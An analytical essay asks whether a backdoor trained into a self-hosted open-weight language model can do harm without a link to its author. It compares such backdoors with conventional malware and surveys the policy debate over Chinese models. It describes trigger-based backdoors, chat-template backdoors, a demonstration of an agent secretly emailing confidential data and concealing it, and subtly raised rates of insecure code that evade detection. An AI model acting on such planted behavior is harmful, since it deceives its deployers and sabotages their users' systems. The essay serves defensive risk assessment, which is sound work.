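# What a hidden model behavior can achieve without command and control

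## Planted behaviors, cues and remote channels

Someone who trains a language model, or retrains a copy of someone else's, can teach it to respond normally to almost every prompt but harmfully when the prompt contains a particular feature. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, gives the example of a software-development model that writes insecure code only when it works for specific entities. Suppose a company downloads such a model and runs it on its own servers. The model writes sound code unless the task names one particular customer, in which case it writes code with weaknesses that an attacker could later use.

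The model runs inside the company's network and sends no reports outside it. The person who planted the behavior may not know that the company downloaded the model or that it works for the named customer, and cannot correct a mistake or stop the attack. Conventional malware usually maintains a connection to whoever sent it. How much harm a hidden behavior can do without one depends partly on how models run.

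The harmful response is a *planted behavior*, one that someone deliberately trained into the model and that stays dormant in ordinary use. The *author* is whoever planted it, which could be the laboratory that made the model or a stranger who altered a copy and republished it. The *deployer* is the organization that runs the model and decides what it may see and do. The *cue* is the feature of the prompt that triggers the behavior. Here it is the customer's name, but it can also be a topic or a date. A *misfire* occurs when the behavior activates on someone the author did not mean to harm, such as an unrelated firm with the same name.

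Technical papers call the planted behavior a backdoor and the cue a trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) defines a backdoor as a rule that makes the model produce the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present and leaves its behavior unchanged on clean input. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example. Its researchers took a model that answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, and trained it to agree with the user's suggestion whenever a certain short phrase opens the prompt. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted, and it is close to 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger that the model answers correctly, and a well-hidden backdoor leaves it unchanged, at about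 0.88 for these models. A deployer who runs ordinary tests measures only clean accuracy, and would have to guess the phrase to find it by testing.

### What weights can and cannot do

A language model consists mostly of *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's output. In a February 2026 post on detecting backdoors, Microsoft describes them as "large tables of numbers" and distinguishes them from the code that turns them into answers. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. It is *self-hosted* when it runs on hardware that the user or their contractor controls.

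To run a model, software splits the prompt into short pieces of text called tokens and converts each into numbers. It then combines these numbers with the model's weights through multiplication and addition, one layer after another, until it has a score for every token that could come next. It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A paragraph of output takes a hundred or more rounds.

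A model's weights contain no instructions for opening a file or contacting a server, and planting a behavior only changes the values of those weights. Together AI's *function calling and tool use*, a guide from a company that hosts models, states that the model has no internet, shell (a command line for controlling a computer) or file system, and can produce only text. The file format used to store weights can also exclude executable code. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a format that holds only a short header and raw numerical data, so loading the file cannot run code on the machine.

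Weights alone therefore cannot open a network connection, however they are trained. They can change the model's output text, and any harm has to come from how people or programs use that text.

### The tool loop and the two exits for harm

Quite a lot can happen to it. A *tool* is an action that the surrounding software carries out at the model's request, such as running a command or sending an email. Rescorla calls that software the agent wrapper, and the exchange goes roughly like this:

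1. The wrapper sends the model the user's prompt, along with a list of the available tools and a description of each.
2. The model outputs text. This is either an ordinary answer or a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs.
3. If the output is a request, the wrapper reads it and either refuses it or carries it out.
4. The wrapper adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again on the longer text.
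5. The loop continues until the model outputs an ordinary answer, which the wrapper passes to the user.

Google's *function calling* documentation describes the same division of labor between application, model and external functions. In Together AI's worked example, a user types one sentence asking a coding agent to fix a failing test. The model requests two files, then a test run, then an edit, then another test run, and the software performs each in turn.

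The deployer can intervene at the third step. Together AI warns that "a tool request is not authorization" and advises human confirmation for anything irreversible, such as sending money or deleting data. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted behaviors that made models emit text in the format of a tool request, but was careful not to claim that any action would follow. Whether one does depends on how the software parses the text, what permissions it holds and whether it checks for authorization. The authorization check exists only if the deployer has built it. In Rescorla's account of the basic loop, the wrapper runs the tool and returns the result without even notifying the user.

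So a planted behavior can cause harm only if a person accepts its output or a tool executes it. In the coding case, a programmer might read the weakened code and approve it, or an agent might write it straight into the company's files.

In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) built a small demonstration of the tool exit to test the belief that running a model locally makes it safe. The model served as an assistant in an imaginary drug laboratory. When given a prompt containing confidential research data, it called its email tool to send that data to an outside address, then gave a helpful answer that did not mention the email. The tool was a dummy and sent nothing. I would not conclude much from one displayed example from a very small model, and Kaplan's company sells software that monitors agents.

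The demonstration also assumes that the deployer lets the agent write to any address. Within those limits, it shows that a model's weights can store a destination as well as a behavior, so the agent can send the data to an address that no user typed.

That demonstration depended entirely on *outbound access*, the ability of a machine or agent to send data to addresses outside the deployer's network. Rescorla advises assuming that the model is as malicious as it could be, in which case the capabilities the deployer grants the agent set the main limit on the damage. An agent with no tools can get data out only through a person.

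### Code that travels with the weights

A model download often contains more than weights, and the extra parts can include ordinary malware. Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, warns in its *Pickle Scanning* guide that loading a file in the pickle format, PyTorch's default for weights, can execute arbitrary code. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes one such file, which gave an attacker a shell on the victim's machine as soon as someone loaded it. CNCF's *nullifAI* entry records two more that connected to a fixed internet address. The security firm ReversingLabs found them in February 2025, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of disclosure.

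Scripts that come with a model can do the same. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports on a counterfeit OpenAI model whose loader script fetched a program that stole passwords and other data. The script looked up its next command on a public web page, so the attackers could change what victims received without changing the repository. The stolen data went to a server the attackers controlled. This is ordinary malicious software distributed with a model, and it opens its own connections without relying on the model's weights.

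The chat template is an intermediate case. It is a small program that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects, and it runs every time someone uses the model. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) altered templates, without changing the weights, so that a cue in the user's message made the template insert hidden instructions into the prompt. Across eighteen models, the cue cut average factual accuracy from 90% to 15%. A template that runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment, can only rewrite the prompt unless a flaw in the surrounding software lets it run code of its own. The developers of a popular library for local models patched one such flaw in 2024. A malicious template thus normally depends on the same two exits as a planted behavior. It is much easier to inspect, because a deployer can open it and compare it with the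 maker's original, whereas Rescorla considers it impractical for a customer to inspect the weights for malice.

In a case from November 2026, a researcher found five malicious repositories on Hugging Face, used in two campaigns, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). In one campaign, an altered template made the model open its replies with a command that did nothing unless the user ran it. The program it installed then contacted a control server, as conventional malware does. In the other, hidden instructions told agents with terminal access to download and run a script themselves. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a Hong Kong report by 黃, counts 2,807 downloads of the models before Hugging Face took them down, but neither report gives the number of machines infected.

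*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* separates the risk that a hosting company misuses the data, which self-hosting mostly removes, from the risk of malware in the code or file format. A deployer can address both risks and still run weights that contain a planted behavior.

### Six functions of command and control

An *implant* is conventional malicious software inside a victim's system. *Command and control* is the remote channel through which an operator receives reports from an implant and sends it instructions. MITRE, a non-profit organization that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists many ways to build such a channel. Operators hide commands in ordinary web or email traffic, send in new tools, and sometimes use one-way channels that return no answer. They can reach a disconnected network through removable media if they have compromised a machine on each side.

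MITRE groups these techniques by method. They serve six functions for the operator, and the table shows which of these a planted behavior can still serve in self-hosted weights with no outbound access.

| Function | Implant with a remote channel | Planted behavior without outbound access |
|---|---|---|
| Report the victim's identity | The implant sends back details of the machine and its network | Lost: the model cannot tell the author who runs it |
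| Select targets | The operator reviews the victims and picks some to pursue | Survives in part: the author chooses in advance, through the cue |
| Send instructions | The operator issues commands as events unfold | Lost as a live link, though text that reaches the prompt can still act as a cue |
| Update the implant | The operator repairs it or adds new abilities | Lost: a new version arrives only if the deployer installs one |
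| Carry data out | The implant sends files to the operator | Lost: output stays inside until a person or a product takes it out |
| Withdraw | The operator orders the implant to stop or delete itself | Lost: the behavior ends only on a condition that the author trained in, or when the deployer replaces the model |

The entry on instructions is the least clear-cut. Rescorla points out that a model is easier to subvert if it needs outside resources to do its job, because those resources might trigger the malicious behavior. An author who can get the model to read a document has something like MITRE's one-way channel, but a limited one, because the document can trigger only behavior that training already planted, and the author gets no reply.

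How much the losses matter depends on the author's goal. Stealing the company's files requires a way to send data out, but weakening the code for one customer doesn't, because the company delivers the weakened code when it ships the product. The author must still have guessed correctly, months earlier, that someone working for that customer would use this model.

A maker that serves a model from its own computers, however, keeps all six functions. It knows its customers by their accounts and receives their data with every prompt. It can single out a particular user, change the model at will, and restore the normal version afterwards. It may not need a planted behavior at all because, as Rescorla notes, a malicious provider can send harmful responses without involving the model.

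## What conventional implants have done with and without a remote channel

Some conventional implants have also had to work without a remote channel, usually because their target machines had no internet connection. Their results are a rough guide to what a planted behavior might achieve on its own. The first example, for comparison, is an attack in which the operators had a channel and made full use of it.

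### SolarWinds and the value of a channel

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report from the US government's audit office, dates the break-in at the company to as early as January 2019. It records the government's conclusion that the intruder was Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, though Russia has denied this.

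According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruders tested in October 2019 whether they could insert code into Orion while the company was building it. They then put the implant into versions released between March and June 2020, which customers installed as ordinary signed updates. Krebs on Security (2020), citing a company filing, reported that about 33,000 customers used Orion and fewer than 18,000 may have installed a version with the malicious code.

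The implant, known as SUNBURST, lay idle for 12 to 14 days on each machine. It then ran the checks described in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) and acted on the results, all without an operator. It stopped if the computer did not belong to an organization's network, or if the network's name was on a list that apparently came from SolarWinds' own offices and laboratories. It tried again later if certain security tools were running or if it could not reach the internet.

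Then the operators took over, and their work covered all six functions of command and control.

| Function | In the SolarWinds attack |
|---|---|
| Report the victim's identity | SUNBURST looked up internet addresses that contained a code for the machine and the encoded name of the victim's network. The attackers ran the server that answered. |
| Select targets | The server's answer kept the implant waiting, activated it or shut it down. |
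| Send instructions | An active implant fetched commands from another server, for example to list files, start a program or reboot the machine. |
| Update the implant | The operators wrote new programs to the machine, including a commercial remote-control tool in at least one case. |
| Carry data out | The implant's messages imitated the usage reports that Orion normally sends to its maker. |
| Withdraw | One type of answer from the server disabled the implant permanently. |

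Eckels and colleagues suggest that the operators used the off switch on victims who did not interest them or whom they had finished with. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain* (2020) adds that the operators removed their backdoors once they could log in with genuine credentials.

The SolarWinds attackers pursued very few of the organizations they could have reached. SolarWinds estimates that they hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack* cites a White House count of about 100 private-sector entities and nine federal agencies. SolarWinds had a reason to prefer a low number, but both counts are less than 1% of the possible 18,000 organizations. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* describes the chosen victims as high-value customers and the attack's main purpose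 as espionage.

Some SolarWinds customers had installed the infected version on servers without internet access. SolarWinds says SUNBURST could not have affected them because it could not contact its operators. The attack depended entirely on this remote channel, since SUNBURST was mostly a way to let someone in and contained no harmful action of its own.

The channel also gave defenders a way to identify victims. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft had taken over a key domain the intruders used to control infected machines, and would soon have some idea of which customers were affected. Eckels and colleagues advised organizations to search their own network logs for lookups of the same domain, which a behavior planted in self-hosted weights does not make.

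### Acting on a recognized target

Without a remote channel, an implant's author has to decide before release what operators would otherwise decide later. Such implants have acted when they detected a target, acted on every machine they reached, or left an opening that someone could use later.

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, was designed to identify and sabotage specific industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, it looked for a controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of motors, from either of two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland. It was written for converters running between 807 and 1,210 hertz.

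If the equipment matched its target configuration, Stuxnet monitored it for about 13 days. It then raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz and let normal operation resume. About 27 days later, it dropped the frequency to 2 hertz, then raised it to 1,064 hertz, and the cycle began again. Stuxnet also hid the altered code from any engineer who inspected the controller.

The code's developers must have known a great deal about one plant. Symantec reasons that they needed a replica of the equipment for testing and the plant's design documents, since every controller has its own configuration. It estimates that the work took five to ten core developers perhaps six months, not counting managers and testers. Symantec calls this reconstruction speculation, but the exact figures in the code are hard to explain otherwise.

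Stuxnet had a remote channel through two control servers, and infected machines on the same local network passed newer versions to each other. But the computers that programmed the controllers probably had no internet access, so the attackers put everything needed for the sabotage into the worm itself. At the time of its report, Symantec had not seen the attackers send any further programs through the servers, but they did release revised versions of the worm. Symantec found three variants, which the attackers introduced at five organizations between June 2009 and May 2010, targeting some organizations more than once.

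The worm also spread much further than necessary. Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to those five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. By late September 2010 it had counted about 100,000 infected machines, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Symantec calls the infections elsewhere "collateral damage", although the sabotage code would have stayed inactive on a machine without the right controllers attached. The more serious consequence for the attackers was that outsiders obtained copies and worked out what the worm was looking for.

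Symantec warned against drawing conclusions about who was responsible for Stuxnet. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it to damage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Neither government has officially confirmed this. The amount of damage is also uncertain. Iran's president said in 2010 that malicious software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, and outside analysts estimated that the plant may have lost about a thousand.

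Gauss, spying software that the security company Kaspersky announced in 2012, hid its target even from someone who had the code. Most of Gauss was conventional. SecurityWeek describes a program that stole passwords, browser histories and banking details, mainly from users in Lebanon. But one module carried an encrypted payload, and Kaspersky explains that the key came from the configuration of the victim's machine. The key depended partly on the name of a program folder, whose first character had to come from an extended character set, such as Arabic or Hebrew.

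Gauss did not need to contain a description of its target. On each machine it collected several pieces of text, computed a key from them and tried to decrypt its payload. If the key was wrong, nothing happened. Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* recounts that Kaspersky could not break the encryption and published the details to ask outsiders for help. Cryptography Engineering's *On Gauss* (2012) suggests that the designers had learned from Stuxnet, whose unprotected code researchers quickly decompiled. In Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption*, a Kaspersky researcher said that even a successful decryption would probably not reveal which configuration the attackers wanted.

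This made misfires extremely unlikely, but Gauss's developers had to know the names of folders on a computer they may never have touched. If the computer's owner had removed or renamed the program before Gauss arrived, the payload would have stayed locked. The developers would not have found out unless another part of their operation was watching the same machine. There is no public evidence that the payload ever ran.

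A third case, made public only in 2026, comes closer to what a language model could do. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) analyzes an implant from 2005 that changed the results of engineering calculations. The implant used 101 rules to find specific instruction sequences in programs and alter them in memory. When the researchers ran those rules against a large collection of software from the period, fewer than ten files matched two or more. The strongest matches pointed to three packages for tasks such as crash simulation, structural analysis and modeling water movement.

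The implant stole nothing, and any damage would have come indirectly, when engineers trusted a wrong result. An engineer might have caught the error by repeating the calculation on another computer, so the implant could copy itself across the local network to make the second computer give the same wrong result. Its minimal reporting component recorded the names of certain new network connections and passed them to another program on the same machine.

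SentinelLABS has not identified all the programs that fast16 altered, and its analysis shows what fast16 could do but not that anyone suffered a loss. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) says the software was almost certainly state-sponsored, probably American, and used against Iran. SentinelLABS does not go that far. It cites a leaked US National Security Agency (NSA) file that mentions fast16 by name, which suggests that the agency knew about the implant but does not establish who wrote it.

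### Acting on everyone

An author who does not know enough to recognize a target can leave out the code that checks for one. NotPetya, released on June 27, 2017, erased or locked the computers it reached, regardless of who owned them. It entered Ukraine through an update to a popular accounting program and then copied itself from machine to machine. The Maritime Executive's *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection With NotPetya Attack* (2020) reports that it spread uncontrolled to dozens of unrelated companies worldwide, including the shipping company Maersk.

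The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) puts three victims' combined losses from NotPetya at nearly $1 billion. CyberScoop cites estimates of up to $10 billion worldwide. The Russian oil producer Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz were among the companies that reported attacks. If Russian military intelligence officers were responsible, as the indictment alleges, they hit their own country's firms and could not call the attack off. Russia denies responsibility, and no court has tried the six men.

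It is harder to say how much of this the attackers intended. Ukraine was plainly the main target. Anyone who releases a self-copying program into the Ukrainian offices of international companies should expect it to reach their other offices, but the attackers may have been indifferent to that spread or may have wanted to punish firms for doing business in Ukraine.

The attackers seem to have had enough information to pick their victims one by one, much as the SolarWinds intruders did later. The security firm ESET reported in July 2017 that a backdoor hidden earlier in the same accounting program had collected the official registration number of each company that used the program. The attackers nevertheless chose malware that did not use these numbers.

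NotPetya demanded a ransom, but the attackers could not restore the files of victims who paid. Analysts found that the identification code it displayed to each victim was random, so the attackers could not use it to work out a decryption key. Unlike destruction, extortion normally requires some form of contact afterwards.

A planted behavior could affect everyone too, if its author left out the cue or chose one that appears in nearly every prompt. But weights do not copy themselves to other machines, so the harm would reach only people who installed the model or relied on its output. Deployers would also probably notice the behavior in ordinary testing, because the model would misbehave from the start.

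### Leaving an opening for later

Some implants weaken a system in a way that only their author can exploit, without doing any damage themselves. The author does not have to know the victim in advance, but must eventually find another route to the machine or its traffic.

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of its volunteer maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that affected the program many Linux servers use for remote logins. If an incoming connection carried a command signed with a particular secret key, the server would run the command, while all other logins worked as usual.

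The backdoor sent no reports, so its author would have had to search for affected servers and could use only those that accepted connections from outside. A machine behind a well-configured firewall would have been safe even with the backdoor installed. The secret key kept everyone else out, including other criminals and the researchers who later tried to test the backdoor on their own machines.

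The XZ Utils backdoor went undetected for about five weeks. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long, traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on March 29. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test and development versions of Linux. No one has publicly identified a victim, and the person or group behind the name Jia Tan remains unknown.

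In the case of Dual_EC_DRBG, the attacker would not even have needed to connect to the victim's machine. It was a method of generating the random numbers on which encryption depends, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as a standard in 2006. The weakness was mathematical. In simplified form, the generator keeps a secret number *s* and uses two public points on a curve, *P* and *Q*. There is a rule for adding points on the curve, and *sQ* means *Q* added to itself *s* times. Each round has two steps:

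1. The generator computes *sQ* and outputs most of the digits of one of its coordinates.
2. It computes *sP* and uses one of that point's coordinates as the next value of *s*.

Suppose whoever chose the two points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can take some output, guess the few missing digits and recover the point *sQ*. Multiplying it by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which reveals the next secret number and so all later output. Finding *d* is too hard for anyone else to attempt. Someone who knew *d* and could watch a victim's encrypted traffic might be able to decrypt it without the victim's computer doing anything unusual.

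Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007, without claiming that anyone knew *d*. In 2013 *The New York Times* reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA, which had helped write the standard, had engineered the weakness. NIST withdrew the method in 2014. The NSA has not admitted to planting a backdoor, and no one has publicly shown that it knew *d*.

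Someone else later exploited the same design. In December 2015, the firewall maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorized code in its products. Researchers who examined the products found that an intruder had replaced Juniper's value of *Q* several years earlier. Whoever chose the new value could have decrypted traffic from customers' private networks. A weakness meant for one party can therefore be used by another who gains control of the software.

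Both cases weaken the idea that a system is safe if it never contacts an attacker. The software-development model from the previous section would leave the same kind of opening in the product it weakened. The model's author would still have to discover the flaw and find a copy of the product they could reach.

### Where the analogy fails

The implants that recognized a target tested for exact conditions. Stuxnet checked for at least 33 frequency converters, and Gauss required every character of its input to be right. A language model responds to meaning, so its author could train it to react to a subject or a type of customer, however the prompt is worded. The author would then need to know less about the target. Someone who knows only that a company makes medical devices could not have written anything like Stuxnet, but might be able to plant a behavior that responds to code for medical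 devices. Such a behavior is also more likely to misfire, since many innocent users work on similar things.

A hidden model behavior can also adapt its harmful action to the target. Stuxnet's developers had to work out the frequencies in advance, for equipment they had presumably studied in detail. A coding model writes its answer to fit the program it is given, so it could in principle weaken software that the attacker had never seen. This difference favors the attacker more than any other, although it depends on the model being good enough to introduce a flaw that works and that a reviewer would miss.

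A model has access to much less information than an implant does. SUNBURST read the network's name and the date on a file, and Gauss looked through folders. A model can use only what is in its prompt, which might not mention the customer's name or today's date. A deployer who removes such details may disable the hidden behavior's trigger without knowing it exists.

Ordinary code is also much more consistent than a language model. Stuxnet would have done the same thing every time on the same machine in the same state. Most deployers have their models choose each token partly at random, and the wording of a prompt can affect the result, so a planted behavior may appear on one task and not the next. That inconsistency would have ruined an attack with a single opportunity, but it matters less when a company uses a model every day. If a behavior succeeds on one relevant task in five, and the tasks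 are independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty tasks is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. Repetition also increases the chance of at least one misfire, and there is no operator watching who could stop the behavior after its first success.

A hidden model behavior has no close equivalent of the secret key in the XZ Utils backdoor, at least when its cue is made of ordinary words. Anyone who learns or stumbles on the phrase can set off the behavior, whereas researchers who knew how the XZ backdoor worked still could not use it without the key. An author could better keep an opening private by making the model's output the secret part, such as code with a flaw that only the author knows how to exploit.

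## Three views of how much harm a planted behavior can do alone

American companies adopting open-weight models from China have had to decide how much of this to worry about. Fedasiuk's *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) put the Chinese share of the world's AI workloads at 1% in late 2024 and 30% by the end of 2025. In the summer of 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a cheap open-weight model good at writing code, and the industry began to argue over whether the US government should restrict such models. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic warned of the risks, while a group of start-ups urged the White House not to restrict the models. CNA's *Chinese AI models at the centre of growing divide in Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that by August the US Treasury secretary was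 publicly asking whether Chinese developers had used stolen material, and the Chinese government was objecting to American threats of restrictions.

Much of the dispute was about copying, competition and what criminals might do with a model that rarely refuses a request. People mostly took one of three positions on hidden behavior: that self-hosting removes most of the danger, that a planted behavior can do harm without contact with its author, or that the danger depends on what the deployer lets the model do. All three would also apply to a model from any other country.

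### Self-hosting removes most of the danger

According to Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. If a company downloads the weights, the model's maker can't read the company's prompts or change the answers it receives. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 Just Security article that argues for restrictions, concedes both points.

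The maker of a self-hosted model has to decide everything a planted behavior will do before release, and it gives the same file to everybody, including rivals and security researchers who would be eager to expose it. Outsiders also studied Stuxnet's code, but its makers were anonymous. A commercial laboratory releases a model under its own name and would probably lose most of its foreign customers if someone found a planted behavior in it.

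Owning a copy also lets the deployer change it. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports on work by the company CTGT and quotes a former chief privacy officer of Apple, who calls the models "raw materials" and doubts, given that work, that a ban makes sense. Being able to change the model is a good reply to worries about censorship, but it helps less against a hidden behavior. CTGT knew what it wanted to remove and could check its success by asking the model about forbidden subjects, but a deployer can't run that check without knowing the cue that triggers the behavior.

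People often cite Jensen Huang on this side. According to Just Security, Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia in July 2026, told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". Semafor adds that he thought Chinese models would bring the technology to more people and businesses. In the remarks these outlets report, he argued from quality and access, and did not claim that running a model on one's own hardware makes it safe.

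The best evidence for this position is that nobody seems to have caught a model's maker planting such a behavior. According to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World reported in August 2026 that no one had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model. Her report covers the makers' own releases, not copies that strangers have altered and republished.

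How reassuring the lack of reports is depends on how likely someone would have been to find a backdoor if one existed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a given maker planted something and, if so, a 20% chance that outsiders would have found and published it by now. The lack of any report then lowers the 5% only to about 4%. If the chance of discovery and publication were 90%, it would lower the 5% to about 0.5%. A carefully made behavior seems closer to the first case, because it produces no network traffic to trace and doesn't show up in ordinary tests.

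Several people who defend the use of Chinese models have money at stake. Il Giornale's *Una minaccia nascosta”. Perché l’intelligenza artificiale cinese sta spaccando la Silicon Valley* points out that Nvidia sells chips whoever makes the model, so it gains when more models are in use. The same article says that more than two hundred companies in a start-up association asked the government not to ban foreign open-weight models. One founder told Semafor that restrictions would instantly kill hundreds of companies. He may well be right, but that isn't evidence about what the weights contain.

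### A planted behavior needs no contact with its author

Kaplan, whose small demonstration of an email-sending assistant appeared earlier, compares an agent to an employee hired without a background check and given the company's data and tools. Disloyal employees don't need outside instructions to find the important files, because the employer has already told them where the files are and what they are for, and given them access.

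A company that deploys a model voluntarily gives it much of what the SolarWinds operators needed a remote channel to get. The prompt supplies the data, the task indicates what matters, and the permissions let the agent act. This is true whether the company runs the model itself or pays a trusted American host to do so, because even an honest host will run the weights with any planted behavior intact.

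Kaplan contrasts this with a rule from the programmer Simon Willison, who calls an agent dangerous when it combines private data, untrusted input and a way to send data out. Security teams often respond by keeping untrusted text away from the agent. In the case Kaplan describes, the untrusted input is already in the weights, so that precaution does nothing. The other two parts of Willison's rule remain useful.

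Political censorship shows that a maker's training can affect users without a remote channel. Kaplan cites a study that found DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, still censored its answers when researchers ran it offline on their own hardware. Just Security adds that self-hosted Chinese models may deny the Tiananmen Square massacre, and that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states. Censorship is easy to find, though, because anyone can ask about Tiananmen. These cases show that a trained behavior remains in the weights wherever the model runs, which nobody in this debate doubts, but they leave open whether a maker could keep a more damaging behavior secret.

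Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* says that having a model's weights "cannot prove the absence" of a backdoor, so even a careful buyer can't rule one out by inspecting the model. The weights are the compressed result of training, and they don't show what text the maker used, what it filtered out or poisoned, or whether it added a rare behavior triggered by a cue. Research on finding and removing such behavior has had some success, but it can't establish that a model is free of it.

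This argument is sound, but it applies to every open-weight model, including American ones, so it gives no reason to think that any particular model has been tampered with. Sequoia Capital says it is not accusing Qwen, Kimi or any other Chinese model. Kaplan looked for public evidence that a state had given its laboratories a backdoor to install, and found none. He thinks that whether this has happened doesn't matter to someone defending a computer, because the method exists and nobody can audit the result. But a defender with a limited budget has to consider how likely an attack is.

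#### A coding agent that makes slightly more mistakes

The planted behavior that asks least of its author may be one that merely makes a coding agent a bit worse. Imagine that a company's agent makes 10,000 changes to its software each year, and that 1% of them contain a serious security flaw even when nobody has interfered. That gives about 100 flaws. A planted behavior raises the rate to 1.1%, which gives about 110. (All these numbers are invented.)

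The company would struggle to notice the planted behavior. Chance alone would move the annual count by about ten in either direction, as much as the behavior does. To tell the two rates apart reliably by the usual statistical standards, the company would have to compare about 160,000 changes from this model with as many from a clean one and find every flaw in both sets. No single flaw would look suspicious, because human programmers and clean models make the same mistakes all the time.

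The author would need no report from the victim, no particular target and no tool that sends data out, but wouldn't gain much. An attacker who studied this company's software could already look for the 100 ordinary flaws, and the behavior adds only ten more. The behavior is more valuable if the author knows what kind of flaw to look for, or if many companies use the model. Across a thousand similar companies, it would add about 10,000 flaws a year, though the author would still have to find them.

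Some evidence suggests that the context of a request can change how often a model writes vulnerable code. Just Security cites a test by the security company CrowdStrike, in which DeepSeek R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when prompts mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. In Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, while the one American model did not. Neither result proves that anyone intended the effect. Training a model to avoid certain subjects could accidentally make it perform worse on requests related to them. The deployer gets worse code in either case, but if the effect is accidental, nobody knows in advance where the flaws are.

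People who stress the danger have commercial interests too. Kaplan's company sells software that monitors agents. Sequoia Capital, a venture investor, argues in its essay that American laboratories should sell other Western companies the right to train on their models' output, which would help the sort of company Sequoia invests in. Mint's *Top American AI execs sound alarm on Chinese models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to sell shares to the public, said the Chinese models were an unacceptable security risk without regulation. Some analysts told the paper that the two companies simply want to eliminate the competition.

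### The danger depends on the deployment

Rescorla compares hosted and local models by what the user has to trust. Someone who uses a hosted model must trust the provider to handle the data properly and to give honest answers. Someone who runs a model locally doesn't have to trust anyone with the data, but must still trust whoever trained the model to have made it answer honestly. Rescorla concludes that local models are "somewhat safer". This position concedes a good deal to Sacks, since the maker can no longer collect data or change the model once the user has it, and it also concedes something to Kaplan.

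The remaining danger depends heavily on how the model is used. A planted behavior in a self-hosted model that summarizes public documents could mislead an analyst for perhaps an hour, if the analyst then reads the originals. If the same weights run an agent that edits a power company's control software and installs its own changes, a single bad output could cause a blackout. Despite its warnings, Sequoia Capital similarly thinks the risk may be acceptable in many consumer products but not in defense, intelligence or critical infrastructure.

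A deployer has good reason to limit an agent's powers even if the maker is honest. Rescorla notes that nobody knows how to secure an agent completely, and that models sometimes do damage without an attacker. A company that has restricted its agents because it fears accidents already has much of the protection it needs against planted behavior. It doesn't have all of it, because someone planting a behavior can choose one that a typical deployer is likely to allow, while accidents happen at random.

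The most detailed policy proposal of this kind comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS published it in Just Security, and the title lists its three steps in order.

The first is to test Chinese models and publish the results. The article says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, examined DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but officials did not publish the findings for months. A joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 appeared within days. CNAS thinks $60 million a year would pay for regular testing, and that private companies have done too little. Microsoft is the only large cloud provider to have said publicly that it tested a particular Chinese model, and it now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly.

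The second step is to turn the tests into standards that define a trustworthy model, whichever country it comes from. These would initially be voluntary. Cloud companies and large customers might adopt them first, and the government could later write them into its contracts, as it did with an earlier standard on protecting sensitive information.

The last step is to restrict some models, developers or uses based on the results. CNAS opposes an immediate ban, partly because nobody can recall weights already downloaded. It suggests using the Commerce Department's powers over foreign technology, and cites the department's 2024 ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software and its 2025 rule on Chinese internet-connected cars.

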